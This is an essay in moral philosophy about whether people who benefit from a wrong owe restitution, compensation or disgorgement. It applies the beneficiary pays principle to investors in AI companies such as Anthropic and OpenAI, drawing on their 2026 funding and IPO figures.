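# Benefiting from Wrongdoing and What AI Investors Might Owe

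## Benefiting from a wrong, and how AI investors make their money

Most thinking about wrongs and their repair involves two parties, a wrongdoer and a victim, and the wrongdoer must make good what the victim lost. The case is harder when a third person, who took no part in the wrong, benefits from it. Many philosophers hold that benefiting from an injustice can by itself create a duty to help remedy it, a claim known as the beneficiary pays principle.

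The principle may apply to people who own shares in companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Some critics believe that these companies expose the public to serious danger and have no right to do so. If the companies' work does wrong someone, then many shareholders who did not develop the technology themselves have made money from a wrong, and some have made a great deal.

In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry imagine a father who bribes a Harvard official to admit his child. The child doesn't know about the bribe and does very well out of the degree. At fifty, while settling the father's estate, the child finds the correspondence and the canceled check. Harvard's records show who was next on the waiting list. That man took the rejection badly, became a car mechanic, was in and out of jail and has led a fairly unhappy life.

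People tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the child was wrong to benefit, whether the child must now give up the benefit, and who should receive it. Goodin and Barry think that the child did nothing wrong, because the child does not inherit the father's guilt along with the place at Harvard. They also think that the child must give up the gain on learning where it came from. Showing that the man on the waiting list should receive it takes a further argument, even though he looks like the obvious recipient. Someone could be sure that the gain should be given up without knowing who should get it. Similarly, a shareholder who sells at a profit and gives the profit to an animal shelter has given up the gain, but if the people whom the company endangered had a claim to it, she has not paid what she owed.

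The child in this story is an innocent beneficiary, someone who gains from a wrong without committing it, contributing to it or being able to avoid the gain. Few investors fit that description. Most are voluntary beneficiaries, because they could have avoided the gain by not buying the shares.

### What the remedies measure

Suppose a man steals $1,000 from Vera and gives it to his nephew Ben as a birthday present. Ben suspects nothing and uses it to buy shares that are now worth $1,500. Without the money, Vera misses her rent and has to move, which costs her another $1,200. The uncle then dies penniless.

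Restitution means handing back the particular thing or sum that belongs to someone else, so Ben would return $1,000. Lawyers often use the word more widely, for the whole law of recovering gains. Disgorgement means giving up what the holder gained, which here is $1,500. Compensation is a payment measured by the victim's loss, which for Vera is $2,200. If Ben's shares had fallen to $300, he would have to give up only $300 under disgorgement, but Vera's loss would still be $2,200.

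Each of these sums except the first depends on a baseline, the situation we compare with a person's present holdings to decide whether and how much they have benefited. The natural baseline for Ben is a world without the theft. In that world he has no present and no shares, so his gain is the full $1,500. But if he hadn't stolen, the uncle might have given Ben $400 of his own money. Ben would then have bought the same shares, which would now be worth $600, so his gain from the theft would be only $900. If Ben gained the full $1,500 from the theft and pays Vera $2,200 in full compensation, he ends up $700 worse off than if his uncle had never stolen anything. Some defenders of the beneficiary pays principle therefore accept a net-benefit cap, under which Ben would pay no more than he gained from the theft.

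Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, concedes that real baselines are much harder to determine than this, because history could have gone in endlessly many ways without the injustice. The difficulty is acute for AI shares. An investor's position could be compared with a world where the company never existed, where it worked more slowly and carefully, or where the same money sat in a fund of ordinary stocks. The same investor may have gained a lot by one of these comparisons and almost nothing by another.

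### Gaining from a wrong and helping it along

A person who knowingly buys stolen goods from a thief benefits from the theft, but the main complaint against him is that he took part in the crime. The English jurist William Blackstone counted as an accessory after the fact anyone who, knowing of a felony, "receives, relieves, comforts, or assists the felon". Goodin and Barry set accessories aside because they owe a contribution-based duty, which arises from having helped to cause or carry out a wrong, while a benefit-based duty requires only having gained from one.

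An investor who puts new money into an AI company may have both duties. Her money pays for computers and salaries, so if the work is wrong she has helped it along, and if the shares rise she has profited too. The two grounds come apart easily enough, though. Someone who buys $10,000 of new shares in a company that then fails has contributed and gained nothing. Someone who buys $10,000 of old shares from a departing engineer and sees them double has gained, and the company has not received a cent from the purchase. (Buyers of old shares may still help the company indirectly, by holding up the price at which it can sell new ones.)

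If an investor has both contributed to a wrong and profited from it, the profit might add nothing to what she owes, if her contribution already obliges her to pay in full. It might also settle the amount, because a small contribution to a vast enterprise is much harder to put a figure on than a profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated in October 2026 that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A late investor could say, with some truth, that Anthropic had hardly spent any of her money, but not that she had hardly gained. Her excuse is weaker than it sounds, since a large cash balance helps a company make large commitments, and Anthropic had by then committed itself to $895.4 billion of spending on computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating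 loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Still, working out how much of that commitment her money made possible would take a long argument.

AI companies also differ from the textbook cases because they still exist and can pay for any wrongs themselves. Goodin and Barry assume that the wrongdoer is no longer available to pay, and the father in the Harvard case is dead. Butt thinks that an offender's duty to the victim generally comes before anything a beneficiary owes. Anthropic and its rivals have more money than nearly all of their shareholders, so anyone who thinks the shareholders should pay has to explain why the company should not pay first.

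### Where the argument began

The modern debate about benefiting from wrongdoing started with hiring. In 1973 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Preferential Hiring". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, the philosophical literature on that subject took off with this article and one other. Thomson defended universities that preferred women and black candidates as a way of making amends. An obvious objection was that young white men would lose out because of wrongs that other people had committed. Thomson granted that few of them had personally wronged anybody, but replied that "they have profited from the wrongs the community did". Some, she argued, had got places at schools that turned others away. Even the rest had gained confidence from being full members of society, which is an advantage in any competition.

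In a 1975 reply, Robert Fullinwider read Thomson as relying on a general rule that whoever benefits from a wrong shall pay for it, and thought the rule plainly suspect. His counterexample was a homeowner whose driveway gets paved through somebody else's trickery. On his view, only the wrongdoer has to pay. But Thomson's short passage does not commit her to so strong a rule, because it can be fair for beneficiaries to bear some of the cost even if they need not bear all of it. Fullinwider's 1980 book softened the wording to say that the beneficiary must *help* pay.

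Fullinwider also made an exception for people who knowingly and voluntarily benefit from wrongs done to others, unlike the homeowner, who did not ask for the driveway. In that case, Fullinwider wrote, "perhaps it is morally fitting that I bear some of the costs". The wording is tentative, but it comes from the principle's best-known early critic. The exception matters for investors because buying shares is about as voluntary a way to benefit as there is.

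Philosophers later extended the argument from hiring to historical wrongs. In 2007, Butt was considering the claim that Western countries owe something to their former colonies because they still gain from colonialism and slavery, whoever committed the original wrongs. A research project at the University of Oslo added the unequal burdens and benefits of climate change and unjust international trade arrangements. Philosophers wanted to know what moral difference benefiting makes on its own, so much of this literature is about people who could hardly have avoided their gains and had done nothing else blameworthy, a description that fits shareholders less well.

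### How people gain from AI companies

Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, remains private and has put off its own listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*). People make money from both companies in several ways, and how they do so affects whether they have contributed to any wrong, gained from it, or both.

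Founders and employees receive shares for starting the company or as part of their pay. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The founders also keep control. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the filing's projection that a company they own would hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing. Benefit is the lesser issue for founders and employees because they do or direct the work, and if the work is wrong, they are among those who commit the wrong.

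Venture investors and other large backers buy new shares directly from private companies. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and about $840 billion after it. By November, OpenAI was reportedly raising another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). On paper, the February investors had gained at most about 50% in roughly eight months, or less if OpenAI had issued more shares in between.

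Corporate partners made the most striking gains. Amazon financed Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 partly through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives those prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at $97.17, so a dollar lent at the lower price had become about $46 of stock, and a dollar lent at the higher price about $19. Amazon's gain is so large that its size changes little whether it is measured against a world without Anthropic or a world in which Amazon had bought ordinary stocks. Mowshowitz traces an $80 billion "loss" in Anthropic's accounts to the same rise in value, which increased the worth of notes that the company had to honor in shares.

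Amazon was to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, and Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting the rest of its notes. These shares generally carry no votes, so neither company can use them to steer Anthropic. Both companies also supply Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036, and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic is $18 billion. Amazon therefore stands to gain more than its shares alone would suggest, and much of what it contributes to Anthropic is separate from those shares.

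OpenAI's large owners include Microsoft, with a 27% stake, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, with 26%, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). The Foundation controls the business. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). So one of the biggest beneficiaries of AI development exists to give money away, though by the end of 2025 it had given away very little of what it held.

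American companies file a registration statement, Form S-1, before selling stock to the public. Anthropic updated its statement on November 2 with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Rijo's summary of the new figures, the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Investors at this stage gained from the price that other investors would pay for their shares, not from the company's profits. This raises the question of whether such gains count as benefits from what the company does.

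That price changed a lot during the autumn. AI shares were falling when Anthropic first proposed to sell at $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) notes that some people had talked of $2 trillion only weeks before. Anthropic eventually sold at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading opened on November 19 at $111.50 and reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at over $2 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the price had fallen to about $97 roughly half an hour after the opening, and it closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day.

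Someone who bought 1,000 shares in the offering gave Anthropic $83,000 of new money and was ahead by $14,170 at the close. At the day's peak the gain had been $31,990, so anyone who wants investors to disgorge their gains must say when to measure them. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at the opening trade, at $111.50 each, had lost $14,330 by the close. She bought on the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares with each other and the company receives nothing. The seller had done very well, and may have been an employee, a fund or a member of the public who had got shares in the offering that morning.

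Quite a few members of the public bought shares in Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many more people will own a little of the company without choosing to, because index funds buy whatever the index contains, and American workplace pension plans, called 401(k)s, put much of their members' money into such funds. Revell (2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*) expects both to hold Anthropic in time. A nurse whose pension tracks an index may never learn that she is a shareholder. Her fund will mostly buy from other investors, so Anthropic will get little or nothing from her, and she could avoid the gain only by leaving the fund. Among AI investors, she comes closest to the child in the Harvard case, and her gain will probably be tiny.

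## The view that beneficiaries owe compensation to the victims

On the best-known version of the beneficiary pays principle, which Butt defended in 2007, a nurse whose pension fund holds AI shares might owe compensation to the victims of any wrong that produced her gains. She has done nothing wrong herself, and few people would think that she owes anybody money.

### The island

Butt starts from a question that the political philosopher David Miller asked in 2001. Most people agree that someone ought to help malnourished children, but who should do it? Miller gave four grounds for singling out a person or group: they caused the problem, they are to blame for it, they are able to fix it, or they belong to the same community as the people in need. Any one of these can be enough. When different grounds single out different people, Miller thought, we can only ask ourselves which connection seems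 stronger.

Butt then describes a case in which the four grounds seem to give the wrong answer. A, B, C and D each own a quarter of a remote island, behind high fences. They live on the root of a single plant, and each needs 200 kilos of it a year. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. The others work five hours a day and grow the 200 they need. Then D, who finds even five hours too much, secretly diverts the island's underground river to bring B's and C's water to her own land. She does it badly, and the water goes to B instead. The roots grow out of sight, so nobody knows until the harvest, when B digs up 400 kilos and C and D have nothing. D kills herself in despair. C has worked as hard as ever and will die unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

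| | Without the wrong | Actual harvest | If A feeds C | If B feeds C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

D caused C's hunger and was to blame for it, but D is dead. The islanders hardly know each other, so they have no ties of community. The only ground left is the ability to help, and on that ground A should feed C, because she would still have 500 kilos afterwards. Butt thinks this is wrong. A got her surplus by working all day, while B got hers because C's land went dry. The ability to help depends only on what someone has now, not on how she got it, so Butt adds benefit to Miller's list as a fifth ground. On that ground, B should supply the 200 kilos. The three survivors would then have exactly what they would have had if D had left the river alone.

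Benefit is still only one of five grounds, and the others can outweigh it or take its place. If B had gained 10 kilos instead of 200, A would presumably have to provide most of C's food.

The island leaves it unclear how much the injustice matters. Suppose a landslide had diverted the river. B would still seem a better person to ask than A, because she did nothing to earn the extra roots, and yet nobody would have done anything wrong. Butt's answer is that an unjust act distorts the distribution of holdings, and that corrective justice, the part of justice concerned with putting wrongs right, calls for reversing the distortion even when the extra holdings are in innocent hands. (Butt later allowed that plain misfortune might create similar duties, though with weaker reasons behind them.)

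### From condemning a wrong to undoing it

C will die without help, so somebody has to feed her. Most victims are not so badly off. Vera, whose rent money ended up with Ben, had to move house. The common law starts from the rule that losses stay where they fall unless there is a good reason to shift them, and Butt needs to show that an innocent person's gain can be such a reason. The argument is about what it takes to condemn an injustice and mean it:

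1. A moral agent condemns injustice, including injustice from which she happens to gain.
2. If she condemns an act because of the harm it does, she is committed to wanting that harm undone.
3. If she really wants the harm undone, she must be willing to help undo it, at least when this would not leave her worse off than if the wrong had never happened.
4. She holds a gain from the injustice, the victim still bears a loss from it, and nobody else will make up the loss.
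5. So if she keeps the gain, she acts against her own condemnation. She ought to use it to compensate the victim.

Butt imagines an enemy who interferes with a couple's will so that their estate goes to a stranger instead of their child. The stranger tells the child how sorry she is and says she wishes it had never happened, but refuses to give up the estate. Butt thinks her words are worse than empty, because they are incompatible with what she does. As Butt puts it, "The refusal undermines the condemnation." The example is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The child seems to have a claim to the estate itself, as the owner of a stolen car has a claim to the car, and such a claim would not depend on the stranger's having benefited.

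The third step is the easiest to resist, because people often condemn wrongs without offering to pay for the repairs. Someone who deplores a burglary in the next street does not have to replace the window. If condemning the burglary did commit her to that, it would commit everyone else who condemns it too. Butt can reply that a beneficiary is in a special position, since she can pay out of the gain and be no worse off than if the wrong had not occurred. This shows that she can easily afford to repair the harm, but a further argument is needed to show that she owes it.

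Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, identifies another weakness in Butt's argument, which holds that refusing to pay is a conceptual error because nobody can coherently condemn a theft and keep the proceeds. People do this, and we understand them when they do. Parr thinks the argument works better as a moral one, in which anyone who condemns an injustice is morally required to be willing to correct its harmful effects. This version holds even if the refusal is coherent, but it comes close to assuming what Butt set out to prove.

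The argument also doesn't work against someone who doesn't condemn the act. An investor who believes that AI companies run acceptable risks can keep her profit without contradicting herself. If she is wrong about the risks, she may still owe something, but we can't show this by pointing to a conflict in her views. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), Butt conceded that the argument might explain why some people have the intuition without persuading those who lack it.

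### How much a beneficiary owes

Fullinwider's driveway example helps clarify the principle's limits. A man pays a construction crew in advance to repair his driveway and leaves them a note with directions. An enemy swaps the note, and the crew paves the driveway of a neighbor who is on vacation.

Butt thinks people conclude that she owes nothing because the example seems to offer only two choices, paying for everything or paying nothing. Suppose the work cost £500 and added nothing to the value of the house. The neighbor likes her new drive, but she would have paid only £200 for it. If she has to pay the full £500, she ends up £300 worse off than if the wrong had never happened, which makes her a victim of it too. If she pays £200, she is no worse off, and the man's loss falls from £500 to £300. So even if she doesn't have to pay the full £500, she may still owe something.

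This is the reasoning behind the net-benefit cap. Parr notes that a beneficiary also never owes more than the victim needs to be fully compensated. She therefore owes the smaller of her gain and the victim's uncompensated loss. If the enemy paid the man £400, the neighbor would owe only the remaining £100. If the drive had been worth £700 to her, she would owe £500, and whether she could keep the other £200 depends on whether there is a separate duty to give up tainted gains once the victim has been fully compensated.

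Only the neighbor knows what the drive is worth to her, and she can always say that she preferred the old one. For this reason, Butt doubts that the law could enforce many such duties, and wants beneficiaries to assess their own gains honestly. But it is very hard to claim that receiving money was no benefit. Shares with a public price are almost as easy to value, so an investor can't deny the benefit as a matter of taste, as the neighbor can.

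### Who pays first, and how far the duty spreads

Butt is unsure whether the wrongdoer's duty always comes first. A fairly minor wrong can accidentally cause one stranger to lose a fortune and another to gain one, while the wrongdoer gains nothing. Butt doubts that the wrongdoer should then have to pay all the compensation, even if she could afford it. An AI company that runs at a loss while its early backers grow rich partly fits this description, although critics of such companies would not call the wrong minor.

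It also matters why the wrongdoer has not paid. In 2007 Butt considered third parties whose duties begin when offenders "cannot or will not" meet their own. The 2014 article gives only examples of inability: the wrongdoer is dead, has no money, or would fall below a decent minimum by paying. The difference is large for the AI companies, which have plenty of money. If refusal is enough, shareholders could owe something as soon as a company rejects a valid claim. If inability is required, victims should seek payment only from the company until it can no longer pay.

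Butt also limits the duty to the "automatic effects" of a wrong, an idea he takes from the philosopher George Sher. Sher imagined a student who is unjustly refused a place at law school and would otherwise have become a prominent lawyer. Discouraged, the student doesn't apply again the next year and has a much less successful life. Part of the shortfall comes from his own failure to reapply, so nobody owes him compensation for all of it. Butt adds the example of a man whose childhood bully trips him in the street, and who gives up a lucrative career as a circus performer to brood at home. The bully is responsible for the fall but not for the lost career. Butt warns against applying this limit too strictly, however, because a serious injustice can itself damage people's ability to recover from it.

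Markets make the limit hard to apply. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes a "contagion" of injustice, in which a wrong changes what people buy, sell and earn until many strangers are slightly richer or poorer because of it. Butt accepts that they may all have duties, and that European countries without colonies may owe something for colonialism. But when the gains are small and scattered, no one could work out each person's share, and Butt suggests that this might be a reason for governments to compensate victims of crime out of public funds. Butt also thinks the duty should weigh most on people the wrongdoer meant to benefit. Companies generally mean to make money for their shareholders, so even the nurse is in a different position from a stranger who profits through a side effect on prices.

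Beneficiaries also cannot stay innocent indefinitely. Once B knows where her extra roots came from and sees that nobody else will feed C, she wrongs C by keeping them. Butt thinks people who keep their benefits in this way may come to owe more than they did at the start.

### An envelope of cash

Audiences kept disagreeing about such cases, so in 2014 Butt constructed one as favorable to the principle as possible. Your neighbor leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts your hedge instead while you are on vacation. You had written to the same topiarist offering £1,000 for the same peacock, but had forgotten to post the letter. You come home and are delighted. Your neighbor then knocks, and you answer the door with £1,000 in an envelope, expecting the topiarist. She explains what happened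 and asks for the envelope.

Because of the unposted letter, you can't argue that the peacock is worth less to you than it cost her. Butt replaced the driveway with a hedge because the neighbor might still have some claim to a driveway's materials. With the driveway, people could agree that you should pay simply because you had something of hers.

Some people still say that giving her the envelope would be kind but is not a duty. Butt suspects that many of them are really worried about force, and about courts making people pay for benefits they never ordered. The philosopher David Hume had this worry when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and billed him for it. The article takes its title from Hume's complaint. But people can act wrongly even when nobody may compel them to act otherwise. Butt quotes Jeffrie Murphy's example of a man who sits by a pool and lets a child drown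 because he can't be bothered to put down his drink. Murphy held that the child had no right to be saved, but still called the man "moral slime". Butt asks doubters to accept the milder claim that the person who keeps the envelope can deserve blame.

This is easier to accept than an enforceable duty, but it requires less of beneficiaries than many defenders of the principle want. An investor could deserve criticism for keeping her gains even if nobody had the right to take them from her. As Butt admits, the reply also won't persuade people who see no moral issue in the case.

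### Why this victim and not another

C is the only person in need on the island. Usually many people are in need, and it is fair to ask why a beneficiary's money should go to the victim of one wrong when others have lost just as much.

Parr argues that beneficiaries need not give priority to the victims whose losses they gained from. Suppose an embezzler takes equal sums from two people, puts half of the total into an unsuspecting woman's bank account, spends the other half on wine and disappears. The woman spends her share on a circus ticket. As long as nobody knows whose money went where, she should treat the two victims alike, by splitting what she gives up between them or by tossing a coin. Suppose it then emerges that all of her money came from one victim, and that the embezzler spent the other's on wine. On Butt's view, she must fully compensate the victim whose money she received before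 she gives the other anything. Parr thinks this is unfair, because both victims lost the same amount to the same thief and differ only in what he did with their money. It seems even more unfair if the victim who has to wait lost more.

If the woman must return the money only because it is somebody else's property, Parr points out, the wrong plays no part in the explanation, since she would also have to return it if a gust of wind had carried it to her. Property can't explain the Harvard case either, because nobody can hand over an education. The unfairness would disappear if everyone, including the victim who got paid, had a duty to help the neglected victim, but Parr answers that the special link would then make no difference to what each victim ends up with. Parr's own view is that beneficiaries have an extra reason to give up gains that a wrongdoer intended them to have, because keeping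 those gains lets an immoral plan succeed. On this view, the money should go to victims of injustice in general, with priority for those who suffered most.

*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström 2017) accepts much of this but still defends the link between beneficiary and victim. In its main example, Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare, who doesn't know about the theft, and disappears. Someone else steals $100 from David. Clare, Bob and David are equally well off. The question is whether Clare, if she is going to give up the money, has any reason to give it to Bob rather than David.

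Clare has a reason to pay Bob rather than David if Ada meant to hurt Bob. Perhaps Ada found Bob annoying and thought the best way to humble him was to give his money to Clare, the person he liked least. If Clare gives the $100 to David, she no longer gains as Ada intended, but Bob still loses as Ada intended. Clare has to pay Bob to defeat the whole plan. This reason depends on Ada having wanted both to benefit Clare and to hurt Bob. If Ada only wanted to please Clare, and took Bob's money because it was convenient, Clare can frustrate her by giving the money to either man.

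Duus-Otterström's other reason does not depend on anyone's plans. In an example from Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland, Polly bribes a hiring committee to reject Adam, who is clearly the best candidate. Sam gets the job and earns, say, $100,000 a year. Sam would otherwise have taken a job that pays 20% less, which Adam now takes. Adam never owned the extra $20,000 a year, so he can't ask for it back as his property. But he would have had it if Polly had not cheated him, and Duus-Otterström thinks this is enough to make it his in a looser sense. Duus-Otterström uses the term "weak restitution" for returning a benefit to where it would have been without the wrong.

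This view covers quite a wide range of cases. Suppose one country invades another and destroys its oil industry, and a third country earns more from its oil exports because the price rises. Haydar and Øverland think the third country has no special obligation to the victim because, unlike Adam and Sam, the two countries were not competing for a single prize. Duus-Otterström thinks the third country has a special reason to give up the extra revenue, since the invasion moved the money from one exporter to the other.

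Duus-Otterström claims only that Clare has some reason to favor Bob. If David were in desperate need, she should help David instead. Parr thinks that the link gives her no reason to favor Bob, but Sam's case counts against this view, because it would be odd for Sam to toss a coin between Adam and a woman whom somebody else had cheated out of a similar job. The defense assumes that repairing wrongs is a separate matter from sharing things out fairly. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) disputes this and argues that the beneficiary pays principle is defensible only as a principle of distributive justice.

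Neither of Duus-Otterström's reasons applies very well to the people whom AI companies may endanger. Critics accuse the companies of recklessness, not of wanting to hurt anyone in particular, so there is no plan against a victim to defeat. Someone who now faces a small chance of catastrophe has lost some safety, but that safety did not become the shareholders' money the way Adam's salary became Sam's. The link between loss and gain is much closer for a writer whose books a company wrongly used without paying, because the unpaid fee is part of what the shareholders now own.

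### Paying without being at fault

It may still seem unjust to make innocent people pay. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, points out that the law already does so. Under strict liability, people must pay for some kinds of harm that they cause even if they took every care. Couto imagines a motorcyclist who hits Betty because someone has pushed her into the road and then left the country. Betty is badly hurt and misses the final interview for an enviable job, which goes to Jennifer, the weaker of the two remaining candidates. The motorcyclist and Jennifer are equally innocent. Strict liability would make the motorcyclist pay because he caused Betty's injury, while the beneficiary pays principle would make Jennifer pay because she got the job as a result of the wrong done to Betty.

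Couto asks whether two arguments for strict liability also justify making beneficiaries pay. One is that charging an innocent third party is no more unfair than leaving an innocent victim with the whole loss. This may be true, but it gives no reason to charge the beneficiary in particular, since a levy on everyone who shares the victim's birthday would relieve the victim just as well.

The more promising argument is that people can be answerable to victims even when they are blameless. A court that jails an innocent man for six years after a fair trial still owes him an apology. In Couto's example of a beneficiary, terrorists decide that if they injure enough people, they will send €10,000 checks to ten people chosen at random. A recipient would probably feel that she owed the victims part or all of the money, or at least a good explanation for keeping it.

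The motorcyclist acted, while the person with the check only opened her mail. Couto replies that the recipient does act when she decides to keep the money. But a duty to explain oneself is much less demanding than a duty to pay €10,000. The example also gives little support to Butt's view in particular, because the money would feel just as tainted if none of the victims could be found. Couto accepts this and concludes that the argument tends to support giving up the gain whether or not there is anyone to compensate. Couto writes that the victim-centered version of the principle is "still on the lookout for a convincing normative ground".

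Bazargan-Forward (2020) argues in *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?* that a wrongdoer forces the victim to perform a service for everyone who gains. The victim can claim the cost of the damage plus the value of that service, and each beneficiary owes the value of what she gained. In one example, a woman clears a ton of bricks from the path to a river by dumping them on someone's land, and the landowner will have to spend $7,500 to remove them. A man who lives by the river can now reach it too. If access is worth $2,000 to her and $1,000 to him, she owes the landowner $9,500 and he owes $1,000.

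Butt would say that the man owes nothing as long as the woman pays for the damage. Bazargan-Forward holds that he owes the $1,000 whether or not she pays, and that others may force him to pay it. On Bazargan-Forward's view, shareholders in an AI company could not excuse themselves on the grounds that the company has already compensated everyone it harmed.

The man's duty is to the landowner in particular. When the philosopher Abe Roth asked why, Bazargan-Forward replied that the man must pay the specific victim whose setback benefited him. The service idea explains this better than Butt's argument does, because the landowner provided the service. It is less clear why the man is liable at all. Bazargan-Forward holds that people owe compensation only if they are morally responsible for adding to what the victim can claim, and the man has merely found that he can get to the river. The service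 idea may also apply too widely. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a man takes a detour because of a terrorist bombing and finds a hundred-dollar bill, and it is hard to believe that he owes the money to the people injured. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, use a similar case to argue that merely receiving a benefit is never enough to make someone owe compensation.

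### Before an investor owes anything

Suppose an AI company releases a product that costs some small businesses $50 million, and one of the company's shareholders has made $14,000. On Butt's view, she owes the businesses nothing unless four conditions hold.

The company must have wronged them, and losing customers to a better product is not a wrong. They must still bear a loss. Her gain must come from the same wrong as their loss. If the careless release accounts for only a tenth of the rise in the share price, she owes at most $1,400, however much they lost. Finally, the company must have failed to pay. If it pays the full $50 million, she owes nothing more, though her shares will probably be worth a little less.

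## The view that the gain must be given up, whoever receives it

Once the AI company has paid the small businesses in full, Butt's argument requires nothing more of the shareholder. Goodin and Barry would still want her to give up whatever part of her $14,000 came from the careless release. They agree with Butt that a gain from a wrong should go to the victims if possible. But they also think keeping such a gain is wrong in itself, so the duty to give it up remains even when the victims need nothing or nobody can find them.

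The difference could matter for risky technology. If a company takes an unjustified gamble with the public's safety and no harm results, there may be no loss to compensate, but a duty to give up the gain might still apply.

### The least demanding response to an old wrong

In *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013), Goodin considered wrongs so old that most of the usual responses are impossible. To make the wrongdoer pay, we have to know who did it, and the wrongdoer has to be alive. To compensate the victims, we have to identify them or their descendants and work out how much better off they would have been without the wrong. Restitution requires finding the stolen thing and its rightful owner. Disgorgement requires only knowing that someone now holds a gain that came from a wrong, so Goodin argued that it needs the least information of these responses. It may not be ideal,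 but it is possible where the others are not, and doing something about a grievous wrong is better than doing nothing.

Suppose a family firm's old ledgers show that the founder started it with £2,000 from selling land seized by force. The ledgers don't name the people who lived there, and nobody knows where their descendants are. The firm can't compensate them, but it knows the £2,000 came from the seized land.

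It doesn't know how much of its present wealth comes from that £2,000 and how much from two centuries of other people's work. Disgorgement doesn't require information about wrongdoers and victims, but the size of the gain can still be hard to determine. For AI shares, the prices are on record, and the hard question is whether there was a wrong. Goodin's argument also concerns what is practicable, and the ease of applying a duty doesn't show that anyone has it. Charging everyone who owns a piano, for example, would take very little information.

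Someone still has to connect the present holding with the past wrong. Goodin discusses this under the heading "tracking and tracing", and Barry and Wiens explain how tracing works in law. Suppose Bill steals John's car. If Bill gives the car to Susan, John can follow it to her. If Bill sells it and gives Susan the cash, John can trace the car into the cash, which now stands in for it. Tracing works even if Bill keeps John's car and gives Susan his own old one. Say Bill owned $10,000 worth of property, including the old car, and the stolen car is worth $6,000. The theft raised his total to $16,000, and John has a claim to $6,000 of it. If the old car is worth $4,000, John can claim that much from Susan, provided he can't recover the money from Bill and Bill wasn't paying a debt he owed her.

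### The Harvard bribe with different numbers

In the Harvard case, the man on the waiting list has nothing to trace. Goodin and Barry think the graduate whose father paid the bribe should instead pay him what the place was worth to her. They then vary the numbers of beneficiaries and victims to see whether this duty depends on knowing whom to pay.

In one variation, ten people in her year got in through bribes, and Harvard's files name the ten who were next on the list, but nobody can tell which of them lost a place to which graduate. This hardly matters, because each graduate can pay what she owes into a common fund for the ten victims. The fund could be divided equally or give more to those whose lives went worst, but the graduates owe the money either way.

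In another, the graduate is the only one who got in through a bribe, but a fire has destroyed the waiting list. She can find only the names of the 1,000 applicants whom Harvard turned down that year. One of them would have had her place, and the other 999 would have been rejected anyway. If the place was worth $100,000 to her and she divided the money equally, the victim would get $100 and the other $99,900 would go to people whom the bribe didn't harm. That seems a poor way to right a wrong, and Goodin and Barry don't claim to know a better one. They insist only that not knowing whom to pay doesn't entitle her to keep the money. They compare her position with that of criminals under laws that confiscate the proceeds of crime whether or not anyone can identify a victim. They also think her duty is fairly strong, so neither a modest burden on her nor some modest good she could do with the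 money would excuse her from it.

People whom an AI company endangers are often in the same position as the 1,000 applicants. It may be fairly certain that the company will eventually harm someone, but nobody can say whom. If Goodin and Barry are right, investors can't keep their gains on the grounds that nobody can identify the victims.

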